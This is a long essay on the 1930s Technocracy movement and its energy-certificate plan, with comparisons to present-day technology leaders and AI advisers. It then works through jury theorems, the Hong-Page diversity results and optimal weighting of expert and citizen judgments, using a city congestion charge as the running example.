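The *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* (2010) reproduces the plan of government from the movement's 1934 textbook. About 90 organisations, one for each main industry or service, would run everything from steel to education. Superiors would appoint people to their jobs, and ordinary citizens would not vote on anything. The heads of these organisations and a few other directors would form a Continental Control of about a hundred members, who would choose a Continental Director from among themselves. The Director would serve until retirement unless two thirds of the members voted to remove him.

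The textbook's model is the Bell telephone system, in which 300,000 people kept calls going through even though nobody had elected the engineers. When they had to choose between two circuits, they tested both and used the one that worked better.

This is a good argument for letting engineers choose circuits, because everyone involved agrees what a telephone is for. The textbook itself says that experiment can decide "as long as telephone service is the final criterion". A continent has no such single purpose. Engineers can test which of two road layouts carries more cars, but not whether there should be more cars in the city centre. Adair considers this the fundamental failure of the movement's thought. Its members assumed that scientific knowledge would determine what society should look like, and hardly asked what the knowledge should be used for.

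### How an energy certificate would have worked

The movement blamed the Depression on what it called the price system. Money could be saved, stolen, lent at interest or used for bribes, and prices could change while the goods stayed the same. Energy seemed a better measure because making any product takes a definite amount of it. *Introduction to Technocracy* (1933) opens with the physicist Lord Kelvin's remark that knowledge of what you cannot measure is "meager and unsatisfactory".

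Planners would begin by deciding how much energy the continent could use over the next two years. They would subtract what they needed for roads, factories, schools, hospitals and local transport, and share the rest equally among adults. Each adult's allowance would be

a = (E − O) / N,

where E is the total energy, O is the amount subtracted for shared purposes, and N is the number of adults. The textbook's example is an allowance of 100,000 kilogram calories a day, roughly what a Ford of the time used in 50 miles.

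The cost of an article would be the energy used to make a batch, divided by the number of articles in it. If a factory used 23,000 units of energy to make 1,000 pairs of shoes, each pair would cost 23 units. The cost could change only if the factory changed how it made the shoes.

Technocracy Inc.'s *The Energy Certificate* (1938) describes one purchase. A man who works on the blowing engines of a blast furnace has 13,090 units left. At 9:05 p.m. on the 205th day of the year, he buys a pair of size 11 shoes for 23 units. A machine punches the details into his certificate and marks the next one with his new balance, 13,067. The shop cannot spend the 23 units again, as it could with money. Nobody else can use his certificates, and his unspent units expire at the end of the period.

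The punched certificates would go to a central office, which would track purchases and adjust production to match. If people's allowances covered goods that took four billion tons of coal to make, but they bought only three billion tons' worth, the other billion tons would stay in the ground. The office would also know each buyer's sex, age group, district and job. The pamphlet mentions as an advantage that officials could use purchases to trace a person's movements across the continent.

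### What the certificates could not measure

The certificates would have recorded some preferences. Suppose shops have 1,000 pairs of black shoes and 1,000 pairs of brown, all costing 23 units, and that 1,500 people want black and 500 want brown. The black shoes sell out, so the central office orders more. The purchase records don't show how many people went home without black shoes, or whether they minded, but this hardly matters for shoes because the factory can make another batch.

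Technocracy's plan to price things by the energy they used would have been more of a problem where supply could not be increased, as with road space. A city centre has room for only so many cars at eight in the morning. A night-shift cleaner driving home and a shopper driving to a café may use the same amount of energy, so their trips would have cost the same under the movement's rules. A congestion charge deals with the shortage by raising the price until some drivers travel later or take the bus. Technocracy could not have done this because its prices depended only on energy. Officials would have had to decide who could drive, or leave people to queue.

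Prices are a seriously flawed measure of how much people want something when some have far more to spend than others. A rich shopper may pay a charge without noticing it, while a cleaner gives up a trip she badly needs because of it. The movement's equal allowances would have removed most of that problem. If everyone had the same amount to spend, what people were willing to pay would be much better evidence of how much they wanted something. But the movement gave up that evidence by fixing the costs.

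Technocrats expected abundance to make all this unnecessary. The textbook predicted that allowances would be "probably larger than the average ability to consume". A person with more units than she can use gives up nothing when she buys a second pair of shoes, so the purchase shows only that she had some use for them. The greater the abundance, the less the certificates would have revealed about which goods people wanted most. Technocracy Inc. also conceded that the system would not work when goods were scarce, which is when somebody has to choose between them.

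Energy was also an incomplete measure of cost. The planners left out human effort because it came to less than 2% of the energy used. A chair that a carpenter spent a week carving by hand could therefore cost less than one from a factory, even though the carpenter's time was limited. The economist Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that planners could not compare costs like these without market prices. Economists still dispute whether modern computing would help.

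The certificates were also meant to replace voting. The pamphlet describes purchases as the public's "mandate" to the administration, given without representatives or referendums. But citizens could give this mandate only on things they bought for themselves. The planners subtracted the energy for roads and local transport before issuing allowances, so purchases could not show whether residents wanted wider or quieter streets. Citizens also could not use purchases to choose a different Director or reduce tracking.

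### What historians blame

Scott's weak credentials are the most obvious explanation, but it seems incomplete. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* calls his credentials "decidedly shaky" and says he seems to have had little formal education. When newspapers exposed him, it clearly hurt the movement, since its claim to power rested on expertise. Yet Hubbert and Rautenstrauch were real experts, and Technocracy Incorporated recruited most of its members after the exposure.

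The movement's figures were also weak. In August 1932 the Columbia group announced that charts using data up to 1920 pointed to a depression in 1930, only a year after the real one began. By then the Depression was almost three years old, and it is much easier to fit a curve to an event that has already happened. The group never published the full survey, so outsiders could not check it. The American Engineering Council called Technocracy a pseudo-scientific hoax, which was particularly damaging to a movement that wanted to put engineers in power.

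Many accounts treat the Hotel Pierre speech as the turning point. Adair reproduces a count of articles for and against Technocracy by the sociologist Henry Elsner, and it suggests a less dramatic story:

| Period | *New York Times*: for | *New York Times*: against | *Detroit News*: for | *Detroit News*: against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December to 14 January | 10 | 17 | 4 | 17 |
| 15 to 28 January | 8 | 21 | 2 | 2 |

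Scott spoke on the evening of 13 January, so nearly all the articles in the first row came out before anyone could react to his speech. Critical articles already far outnumbered favourable ones. Coverage in the *Times* became more hostile afterwards, with the favourable share falling from 37% to 28%, but a better speaker would still have faced a sceptical press.

Other historians attribute the movement's failure to President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, which offered jobs and relief without abolishing money or elections. The New Deal may well explain why the movement never recovered its influence, but it cannot explain the collapse in January 1933, because Roosevelt took office only in March. Loeb's committee was especially vulnerable, since people who wanted reform through elected government could support Roosevelt's administration instead.

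*Technocracy and the American dream* (Akin, 1977) attributes the movement's decline to the Technocrats' failure to develop a political philosophy that could reconcile their technological aristocracy with democracy. This explanation accounts for most of the evidence. When people asked why they should accept rule by engineers, Scott's only answer was that the engineers knew how things worked and that collapse would leave no alternative. This is a crude form of the argument that greater knowledge justifies greater power.

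Scott also had no plan for gaining power. He skipped Veblen's second condition, an understanding with the workers. The journalist George Soule joked that inevitable change was convenient, because nobody had to worry about bringing it about. A later pamphlet, from 1934, said that leaders would not discuss tactics but hoped to place trained people in strategic positions in industry, which readers could reasonably take for either a research programme or a conspiracy.

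Social Credit, another Depression movement that wanted to reform money, supports the view that strategy mattered. Unlike Technocracy Incorporated, it stood for election, and it won the government of Alberta in 1935, even though Adair considers its ideas no more rational than Technocracy's. One province is limited evidence, but it counts against the idea that Technocracy failed simply because its proposals were strange.

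### Lessons for governments that use experts

The Technocrats never governed, so their failure is not evidence of how well engineers would have run the economy. The problems with energy certificates suggest that they would have caused trouble, but nobody ever tried them with a working population.

The public did not reject experts in general, either. Hubbert himself worked for the Board of Economic Warfare, a US government agency, during the Second World War. Americans who would not hand power to a Continental Director apparently objected much less to engineers and economists working under elected politicians.

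The movement does give a clear example of people certifying their own expertise. Early newspaper reports leaned on Columbia's name, though the university had done little more than lend the group some rooms. Most readers had no way to judge the charts, so they deferred to Columbia. Marx, who could judge them, had seen through Scott more than a decade earlier, but he told only Veblen and a colleague. In the city's case, other transport specialists should therefore be able to examine the nine experts' forecasts and say publicly what they find.

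### Comparisons with AI companies

The Brooklyn Rail's *Technocracy 2.0* (2026) argues that some technology company leaders today have revived the movement's ideas. It points to Palantir, a data company that supplies the US military, immigration enforcement and the tax authority, and to investors such as Peter Thiel, who wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. According to the essay, technocrats in both periods believed that all social processes can be measured and that people with technical skill should therefore direct them. Unlike the original movement, it says, the new technocrats want to keep capitalism and don't need to win over a mass following.

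The likeness is strongest on measurement. Scott's central office would have needed vast amounts of punched paper to learn what governments and companies can now read from ordinary digital records. But like the certificates, these records show what people did with the choices available to them, which may be a poor guide to what they would have wanted.

The comparison is much weaker on who should hold power. Veblen wanted engineers to take industry away from absentee owners, but Thiel is an investor, and the chief executives in the essay run companies for their shareholders. If such people gained political power, it would come at least as much from wealth as from technical knowledge, so "oligarchy" might be a better word for it than "technocracy".

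The essay mainly covers the political ambitions of company leaders, with little on software that drafts advice or sorts consultation replies. Such an AI adviser is closer to Loeb's plan than to Scott's, because elected politicians still make the final decision. It can also take in information that the certificates, which recorded only purchases, could not. For example, if a resident writes that she supports cleaner air but cannot afford the charge, a tool such as Consult can pass on both points.

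Scott's movement and AI advisers are harder to compare on consent. Scott had to make his case to the public, who could turn him down. A council can acquire an AI adviser through an ordinary software contract, and The Brooklyn Rail points out that a company selling to governments doesn't have to persuade the public first. Residents can still vote out the councillors who signed the contract, but only if they know the system exists and have some idea of how it influences decisions.

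## When does a majority of citizens judge better than a few experts?

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem that gives conditions under which a large group of people who each know little will be right more often than a few who know a lot. The Technocrats later assumed that people who know more will make better decisions than people who know less.

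### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem is about a majority vote between two options, exactly one of which is correct. It applies most naturally to factual questions, such as whether the congestion charge will cut journey times by a tenth. It has two premises:

- Competence: every voter has the same probability, p, of judging the question correctly, and p is greater than 1/2.
- Independence: one voter's being right or wrong tells us nothing about whether another is.

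If both hold, the probability of a correct majority rises as the group grows, and it approaches 1 as the group becomes endlessly large. To rule out ties, the theorem considers only groups with an odd number of members. For n voters, the probability is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where k is the number of voters who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which they form a majority.

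If three citizens each have a 55% chance of being right, the probability that all three are right is 0.55³, or 0.166. The probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 0.408. The majority therefore has about a 57% chance of being right, slightly better than any one of them alone.

To see why bigger groups do better, imagine that two people join a group with an odd number of members. They can change the result only if the vote was as close as possible. If the correct side was one vote ahead, two wrong newcomers would overturn it. If it was one vote behind, two right newcomers would rescue it. Subtracting the probability of the first event from that of the second gives the change in P:

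C(n, (n + 1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((n + 1)/2) × (2p − 1).

Everything before the last bracket is positive, so the newcomers help if p is above 1/2 and do harm if it is below.

The majority's chance of being right approaches certainty because, by the law of large numbers, the share of people who are right in a large group will be close to p. Among 101 citizens with a competence of 0.55, that share typically strays about five percentage points from 55%, and a shortfall of that size can lose the majority. Among 1,001 citizens it typically strays by only 1.6 points, so the majority would be wrong only if the share fell more than three times that far below 55%.

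### Nine experts against 1,001 citizens

For the congestion charge, the formula gives these results if everyone judges independently:

| Group | Competence of each member | Chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|---|
| 9 experts | 0.80 | 98% |
| 101 citizens | 0.55 | 84% |
| 1,001 citizens | 0.55 | 99.9% |
| 1,001 citizens | 0.51 | 74% |
| 1,001 citizens | 0.48 | 10% |

If each citizen has a 0.55 chance of being right, a majority of the 1,001 citizens narrowly beats the experts, and about 420 citizens would match them. But this result depends heavily on the assumed 0.55. The 1,001 citizens need a competence of about 0.53 to match the experts, and at 0.48 their majority is right much less often than a single citizen picked at random.

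Strnad (2025) points out in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* that, by the same theorem, if people are even slightly better than a coin toss, a large enough crowd of them will beat any fixed panel of experts, unless someone on the panel is never wrong.

The theorem applies to experts too. A panel of 23 experts with a competence of 0.8 would be right 99.94% of the time, compared with 99.92% for the 1,001 citizens. The council could therefore get a slightly more reliable answer by adding 14 experts to its original nine than by consulting a thousand residents. The new experts would have to be as good as the first nine and not share their errors, which may be hard to achieve if they all use the same forecasting models. Independence is just as doubtful for residents who read the same local newspaper.

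Competence may also fall as a group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann suggest that people in a large, anonymous body may feel less responsible for the result and make less effort. Suppose each resident would study the charge carefully enough to have a 0.55 chance of judging it correctly in a group of 101, but only a 0.51 chance in a group of 1,001. The majority in the larger group would then be right 74% of the time, compared with 84% in the smaller group.

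### Adding weaker voters

Condorcet assumed that everyone is equally competent. Without that assumption, a larger group can be less accurate even if every member is better than a coin toss. For example, if an expert who is right 80% of the time takes a majority vote with two citizens who are each right 55% of the time, the three are right only 70% of the time, because the citizens outvote her when both are wrong.

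The same thing happens to the panel of nine. If two citizens join it and everyone has one vote, its accuracy drops from 98.0% to 97.2%. With about 40 citizens it is down to 92%. After that the benefit of numbers starts to outweigh the loss of average competence, but it takes more than 300 citizens to bring the group back to 98%. A council that adds a few residents to an expert panel and counts all the votes equally may therefore get the worst of both. (Unequal weights can avoid this, if the council knows how competent people are.)

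Paroush proved in 1998 that a majority can stay unreliable however large the group grows. As Dietrich and Spiekermann explain, if each new voter is less likely to be right than the last, and that probability falls quickly enough towards 1/2, even an enormous group may do no better than a fair coin. A sufficiently large group is almost certain to be right if every voter's probability of being right is above some fixed level higher than 1/2, such as 0.51, or if the average stays clearly above 1/2. Neither condition guarantees that each extra voter helps.

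Whether adding people makes a group worse also depends on who joins. In the examples above, the best people vote first and weaker ones join later. If the council instead draws each group at random from the same population, and everyone in that population is better than a coin toss, larger groups are again more reliable. This favours large random samples over smaller ones, but it doesn't show that they are more reliable than the nine experts, who are not a random sample.

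Unequal competence is sometimes an advantage. If three people are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. *More, better or different?* (2024) describes a group with the same average competence in which two members are always right and the third is right 10% of the time. The majority in that group is always right, because the two reliable members are enough to form it. Average competence can therefore be a poor guide to how well the majority of a small group will judge.

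### More than two options

Councils rarely choose between only two policies. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends the theorem to any number of options when the one with the most votes wins. Each voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, even if they are right less than half the time.

Suppose the council asks which of three measures would shorten journeys most: a congestion charge, new bus lanes or a wider ring road. The charge is the right answer, and each citizen has a 40% chance of choosing it, a 35% chance of choosing bus lanes and a 25% chance of choosing the ring road. List and Goodin calculate that, with these probabilities, the charge has an 83% chance of winning among 301 voters and a 96.5% chance among 1,001.

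Accuracy improves much more slowly with group size if people can barely tell the options apart. If each voter has a 34% chance of choosing the right answer and a 33% chance of choosing each of two wrong ones, the right answer wins only 49% of the time among 1,001 voters. It is still more likely to win than either wrong answer, but Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, finds this underwhelming because the group would be wrong more often than right.

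List and Goodin also compare voting rules. With 51 voters and probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the correct option wins 67% of the time if people vote only for their favourite, and 76% under the Borda count, which uses their full rankings. They conclude that people can choose a voting rule for its fairness without losing much accuracy. The nine-point gap seems large enough to matter in a group of 51, but it should shrink in larger groups because both rules become more accurate.

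All these results assume that people vote for the option they believe is correct. But even when everyone wants the right answer, they may have a reason to vote differently. Suppose the council should pay for cameras only if the evidence for the charge is strong, and one of the nine experts privately thinks the charge will work. Her vote matters only if the other eight are split four to four. In that case the experts' opinions favour the charge by just five to four, which is too weak to justify the cameras, so she votes against. If all nine think the charge will work and reason like this, they unanimously reject it.

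Dietrich and Spiekermann doubt that such strategic voting is common. The expert's reasoning assumes that her colleagues are voting honestly, so it fails if they all reason as she does. Many voters would never think of voting strategically. In a large electorate, the chance of casting the deciding vote is also so small that even a slight wish to be honest outweighs the expected benefit of voting strategically.

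### When citizens make the same mistake

A majority can be reliable even when most voters are ignorant. Suppose 801 of the 1,001 citizens know nothing about traffic and guess at random, while the other 200 each have a competence of 0.75. The guesses mostly cancel out, so the informed minority usually decides the result, and the majority is right 99.9% of the time. Writers on democracy sometimes call this the miracle of aggregation.

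The miracle of aggregation requires the guesses of uninformed people to split evenly. If a popular but misleading news report lowers the competence of those 801 people from 0.5 to 0.43, the majority is right only about 35% of the time, even though the other 200 are as competent as before. The main objection to the competence premise is that real citizens are misled in the same direction like this. Caplan's and Althaus's studies both suggest that ignorance shifts opinion in particular directions.

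Neither study shows that voters are right less than half the time, but nobody can assume that they are right more than half the time either. Estlund illustrates this with the US Congress, where Democrats and Republicans systematically vote against each other on many issues. If one party is right on 60% of those issues, the other is right on only 40%, which means that a large share of members do worse than chance even though they are educated, well briefed and advised by staff.

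A vote alone cannot show whether the majority is right. *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* (Goodin and Estlund, 2004) shows that if 60% of a large group of independent voters say a policy will work, their average chance of being right must be close to either 0.6 or 0.4. Someone inclined to trust other people will find 0.6 more believable, and will trust a 70% majority even more, because the alternative is that people are right only 30% of the time.

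Very large majorities are more suspicious. Goodin and Estlund mention the US Senate's almost unanimous vote for the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised military action in Vietnam. Senators are unlikely to have been 98% reliable on such a question, or only 2% reliable. More likely, they all relied on the same false account from President Johnson. If 98% of the replies to the city's consultation predicted that the charge would fail, the council should ask where people got the idea.

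Dietrich and Spiekermann answer the worry about shared mistakes by arguing that systematic incompetence should not last, because someone who finds out that she is usually wrong can become usually right by reversing all her judgments. This works for people who get prompt and clear feedback, such as a driver who always picks the slower of two routes and soon notices. But a voter who is wrong about trade or immigration may never find out, and she would probably not believe someone who told her that she was usually wrong.

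Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, is more pessimistic. He estimates how likely majorities are to be reliable without evidence about the voters, and concludes that the theorem's prediction will almost surely fail. Such results depend on what counts as a neutral starting point. But he reasonably concludes that to trust a majority, we need either evidence that its members are competent or a rule other than one person, one vote.

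The council could test residents' judgment about journey times by asking a sample of them to predict the effects of earlier schemes, in this city or in others, that engineers have since measured. If residents were right about 55% of the time, the council would have evidence for the figure of 0.55. They might still do worse on the charge, which is more controversial than most bus lanes. Many political questions have no agreed set of past answers to test people against.

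### How many options are there?

Defenders of the theorem sometimes argue that citizens must judge at least slightly better than random, because doing worse than a coin flip would take special effort. Estlund objects that "better than random" has no fixed meaning until someone decides how to count the options. He calls this the disjunction problem, because an option such as "anything else" is several options joined by "or".

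The council's question about three measures shows the difficulty. A citizen choosing at random would pick the charge a third of the time, so one who is slightly better than random might pick it 34% of the time. Now suppose the council merges bus lanes and the ring road into a single option, "some other measure". A citizen choosing at random would then pick the charge half the time, so slightly better than random would mean 51%. The chance that a group of 1,001 citizens chooses the charge has supposedly risen from 49% to 74%, although none of them has learned anything about traffic.

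Estlund also uses the story of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. If someone asks them whether the animal is an elephant, each will sensibly answer no, because it could be a hippo, a rhino, a mule or a horse. They do much worse by thinking about the question than they would by flipping a coin, which would be right half the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that Estlund's problem arises only if one option is much more specific than the other. For example, few people would believe that you ate exactly 139 corn flakes this morning, even if you did. People will nearly always miss a truth this specific, but such truths are rare, so they argue that people will still be right most of the time.

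This protects the competence premise, but sometimes makes the vote useless. Suppose the council asks whether the charge will cut journey times by between 10% and 11%, and there is a 5% chance that it will. A citizen who always says no to such questions has a competence of 0.95. But 1,001 citizens who always say no tell the council nothing, and they will all be wrong in the one case in 20 where the answer is yes.

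The council can largely avoid the problem by asking balanced questions, such as whether the fall in journey times will be above or below the median of the nine experts' forecasts. The same care is necessary when an AI adviser sorts open-ended replies into "agree" and "disagree", because the two labels may cover very different numbers of possibilities. Estlund's broader point, that somebody has to show citizens do better than random guessing, still applies even when the question is balanced.

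### Diverse groups of problem-solvers

Jury theorems are about choosing between options that already exist. Another argument for including many people is that they may find better options.

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page tested this idea with a computer simulation in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They placed 2,000 points in a circle and gave each one a random value between 0 and 100. Simulated problem-solvers then searched for points with high values. Each problem-solver had three jumps, such as 1, 4 and 11 places clockwise, and moved whenever a jump led to a higher value. It stopped when none of its three jumps did.

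Hong and Page ranked every possible problem-solver by its average result, then formed one team from the ten best and another from ten chosen at random. Whenever one member of a team got stuck, the next started from that point, until nobody could improve the result. Over 50 trials with jumps of up to 12 places, the ten best reached an average value of 92.6 and the random ten reached 94.5. With jumps of up to 20 places, the averages were 93.5 and 96.1.

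The best individuals tended to use similar jumps, so they got stuck at the same points. The random team was more varied and only slightly less able, since in a typical run the best problem-solver in the whole population scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. The gap in ability between a transport engineer and a resident who has never seen a traffic model is presumably much larger.

Hong and Page also proved that, at some group sizes, a randomly drawn group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individuals. Their theorem assumes that problem-solvers never make a solution worse, that none of them always finds the best one, that every imperfect solution can be improved by at least one of them, and that one of them is better on average than all the others.

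An example adapted from Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, shows how this works. Suppose there are four versions of the congestion charge, and everyone agrees on their value:

| Version | Value | What the engineer does | What the cleaner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: charge all day | 1/4 | Changes it to B | Leaves it |
| B: charge at peak times only | 1/2 | Leaves it | Changes it to C |
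| C: B with earlier buses | 3/4 | Changes it to D | Leaves it |
| D: C with the buses on faster routes | 1 | Leaves it | Leaves it |

The engineer is the better problem-solver, with an average result of 0.75 across the four starting points, against the cleaner's 0.69. But starting from A, the engineer gets stuck at B, and so would fifty engineers who thought exactly alike. Together, the engineer and the cleaner get from A to B to C to D.

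### What the mathematicians object to

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem is false as stated. It fails if two solutions can have the same value, because a problem-solver may then move from one to the other without improving anything. She says the corrected theorem is trivial because it does little more than restate its assumptions.

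Her explanation uses a die to pick among six problem-solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick each of the six at least once, and by assumption all six together always find the best solution. If we instead throw the die 10,000 times and keep the best fifty picks, they will almost certainly all be copies of the single best problem-solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The random fifty win only because the theorem allows unlimited copies of the same individual, whereas a council choosing nine people from a list of applicants cannot pick the same engineer nine times.

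Thompson also reran the simulation and found that teams with the highest possible diversity score did worse than the typical random team. If diversity explained the random team's success, the most diverse teams should have done best. She concluded that the experiment shows the well-known benefits of randomness in algorithms.

Romaniega goes further, arguing that under the theorem's assumptions the random group always ends up agreeing unanimously on the correct solution, which no real public does. With assumptions he considers more realistic, including a ban on copies, he proves a similar-looking theorem in which ability beats diversity. He says the mathematics, properly applied, would support a version of epistocracy. But he regards diversity as one important factor in good decisions and objects mainly to the claim that a theorem has proved it more important than ability.

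Kuehn and Singer have published replies to Thompson, and Romaniega notes that such replies concentrate on the simulation. One weakness in her test is the diversity score, which comes from Hong and Page. The score compares two problem-solvers' jumps position by position, so it rates the lists 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different, even though they contain the same three jumps. A team of ten could get a perfect score with only ten distinct jumps between them, while a random team would typically have about 16 of the 20 possible jumps. If Thompson's high-scoring teams had similarly few distinct jumps, their poor results would be weak evidence on whether real variety helps.

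Another problem is that the random circle gives an expert nothing to understand, because each point's value is unrelated to its neighbours'. If nearby points have similar values, as slightly different road charges probably do, teams of the best performers can do better than random ones. Diverse teams can win again if the population has more methods to draw on or its members work together differently. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicates and analyses Hong and Page's models, reaches what seems the fairest conclusion, that diversity may sometimes beat ability but these models don't provide reliable evidence of when it does.

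### From problem-solving to democracy

The political theorist Hélène Landemore made Hong and Page's work central to her defence of democracy in *Democratic Reason*. *A review of Landemore's Democratic Reason* (Moore, 2016) explains her view that a group's political intelligence depends on its members' competence and their cognitive diversity, or differences in how they see and solve problems. Including more people tends to make a group more diverse, so she expects rule by the many to outperform rule by a few. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) quotes her as saying that a democratic procedure is likely to do better than a council of experts or a benevolent dictator.

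The problems with the theorem weaken this argument considerably, because Landemore needs diverse groups to do better in general, and the models show only that they can do better under certain conditions. She also needs the extra people to think differently from those already present. A thousand residents who all drive to work may add less variety than one cyclist. A council can also increase diversity without consulting the whole city, for example by replacing three of its nine engineers with an economist, a bus driver and a public health specialist.

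Hong and Page also assume that their problem-solvers agree on what counts as an improvement, which may be the assumption that fits politics worst. In the example of the four charges, the engineer accepts the cleaner's earlier buses because both value C above B. A shopkeeper who would pay higher business taxes for those buses might prefer B. The group would then be stuck, however diverse it was, until it settled whose interests should count for more.

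This leaves a modest argument for consulting many kinds of people while options are still open. The argument works even if diverse groups do not beat experts in general, as long as some residents can sometimes improve a plan that experts have stopped improving, and the experts can recognise the improvement.

### What only residents know

In 1927, the philosopher John Dewey gave a simpler reason to expect this. He wrote that the person who wears a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. Elizabeth Anderson developed the idea in 2006, arguing that information about the effects of public policy is spread unevenly across society because people in different places, jobs and social positions experience different effects. One of her examples was village forestry groups in South Asia. Women gathered most of the firewood but had little say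 in the groups' rules, so the groups lacked much of what the women knew about the forest.

The argument that groups judge well by combining their members' perspectives is different from Condorcet's. Estlund points out that the jury theorem works the same way for weighted coins, which do not combine perspectives. If the blind men in the parable vote on whether they are touching an elephant, they get the answer wrong, and adding more of them makes a wrong answer more likely. They may work it out if they tell one another about the trunk, the tusks and the legs.

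A majority vote can override local knowledge. Suppose the charge will work only if early-morning buses are reliable, and 20 of the 1,001 citizens know from experience that they are not. The other 981 have to guess. If they guess evenly, the majority gives the right answer about 74% of the time. If they lean slightly towards believing the buses run on time, so that each has a 48% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 27% of the time. An official who read the 20 replies and checked them against the bus company's records would almost certainly get the right answer.

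For this kind of knowledge, an AI adviser should pay attention to what a reply reports, even if very few people mention it. Ranking topics by the number of replies would put the early buses near the bottom. The adviser should also check such reports, since 20 people can be mistaken or belong to a campaign.

Each resident sees only a small part of the system. A cleaner knows that her bus does not arrive, but not how thousands of drivers will respond to a charge. Someone has to put the parts together, which is a task for the nine experts and their models. An epistocrat could therefore accept everything Dewey said about shoes and still want the experts to decide, after thoroughly surveying residents.

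Anderson argues that officials need to keep receiving information after a decision, because a policy may have effects that nobody predicted. Officials who do not depend on residents' votes can ignore embarrassing complaints, whereas elections and protests make bad news harder to ignore. This is a reason to give residents power as well as survey them.

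## How much should each expert and each citizen count?

The weight of 14 citizens per expert was simply what the experts needed to win the vote. In the early 1980s, researchers worked out what the weight should be if the only aim is to get the answer right. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, showed that the best rule is a weighted majority vote in which each person's weight is

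w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the person's competence and ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction inside the brackets is the odds that the person is right, which are 4 to 1 for an expert with a competence of 0.8. The result assumes that people judge independently, that the two answers are equally likely before anyone votes, and that each person is as good at recognising one answer as the other.

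### Where the formula comes from

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, which describes how much to change our confidence in a claim when we get new evidence. We multiply our starting odds by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose an expert says the charge will cut journey times by a tenth. She would say so with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so her answer multiplies the odds by 4. A citizen with a competence of 0.55 multiplies them by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. People who say the charge will fail divide the odds by the same amounts. If everyone judges independently and the odds start out even, we can simply multiply all these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

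ln(odds that the charge will work) = Σ vᵢ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)),

where vᵢ is +1 if person i says it will work and −1 if not. A total above zero means that the charge will probably work. Because this rule picks the more probable answer for every possible pattern of votes, no other rule can be right more often.

The council can adjust the rule if one answer is more likely to be right before anyone votes, or if one mistake would be worse than the other. If seven in ten similar schemes elsewhere have cut journey times by a tenth, it should add ln(7/3), or 0.85, to the total before counting any votes. If it thinks that installing useless cameras would be three times as bad as rejecting a charge that works, it should require a total above ln 3, or 1.10. Neither change affects how much one person counts relative to another.

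### Seven citizens to one expert

An expert with a competence of 0.8 gets a weight of 1.39, and a citizen with a competence of 0.55 gets 0.20. One expert therefore counts as about seven citizens, and the nine experts together count as about 62.

Suppose the earlier vote, with nine experts and 441 citizens on one side and 560 citizens on the other, had been only about whether journeys will get shorter. The citizens' majority is 119, which is more than 62, so the council should conclude that the charge won't shorten journeys.

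The formula also gives odds of about 90,000 to 1 against the charge working, which nobody should believe. If the charge will work, about 551 of the 1,001 citizens should have said so, but only 441 did, which is too few for chance to plausibly explain. If it won't work, all nine experts are wrong, which should happen to about one panel in two million. Since the votes would be very surprising either way, the most likely explanation is that the assumptions are wrong. Perhaps the citizens' competence is lower than 0.55, or many people on one side share the same mistake.

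A person's power to decide the outcome depends on everyone's competence, even though their weight depends only on their own. Shapley and Grofman describe three people with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. Under the best rule, the third person decides alone because her weight is greater than the other two combined. If the first person's competence rises to 0.65, the first two people together outweigh the third, and simple majority becomes the best rule.

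In another of their examples, two people each have a competence of 0.9 and three each have 0.6. One of the best two alone would be right 90% of the time, and a simple majority of all five 87.7% of the time. With the best weights, the group is right 92.7% of the time. The top two decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't. Weighting also prevents the loss of accuracy that comes from adding two citizens to the nine experts and giving everyone one vote. With weights of 1.39 for each expert and 0.20 for each citizen, the two citizens can never overturn a majority of the experts, so accuracy stays at 98%.

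### Small changes in competence

The figure of seven depends heavily on the assumed competences. This table shows how many citizens one expert should count as:

| | Citizens at 0.51 | Citizens at 0.53 | Citizens at 0.55 | Citizens at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts at 0.7 | 21 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Experts at 0.8 | 35 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Experts at 0.9 | 55 | 18 | 11 | 5 |

The citizens' competence matters most because it is so close to one half. Near one half, a citizen's weight is roughly 4(p − 0.5), so halving her advantage over a coin toss also halves her weight. If the citizens' competence is 0.525 instead of 0.55, one expert counts as 14 citizens, and the experts win the vote they would otherwise lose. The council would need about 1,600 independent answers to questions like this one to distinguish 0.525 from 0.55 with reasonable confidence.

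If a person's competence falls below one half, their weight becomes negative and the rule reverses their answer. If citizens' competence were 0.48, each prediction that the charge would fail would count slightly in its favour. The mathematics is sound, but a council would probably find it hard to tell residents that it had counted their answers against them.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

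Using these weights requires estimating each person's competence. Credentials are a poor substitute for a record of correct answers, and even a record can mislead if it is short. An expert who got eight out of ten past questions right could plausibly have a competence anywhere from 0.44 to 0.97, so her weight could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 3.7.

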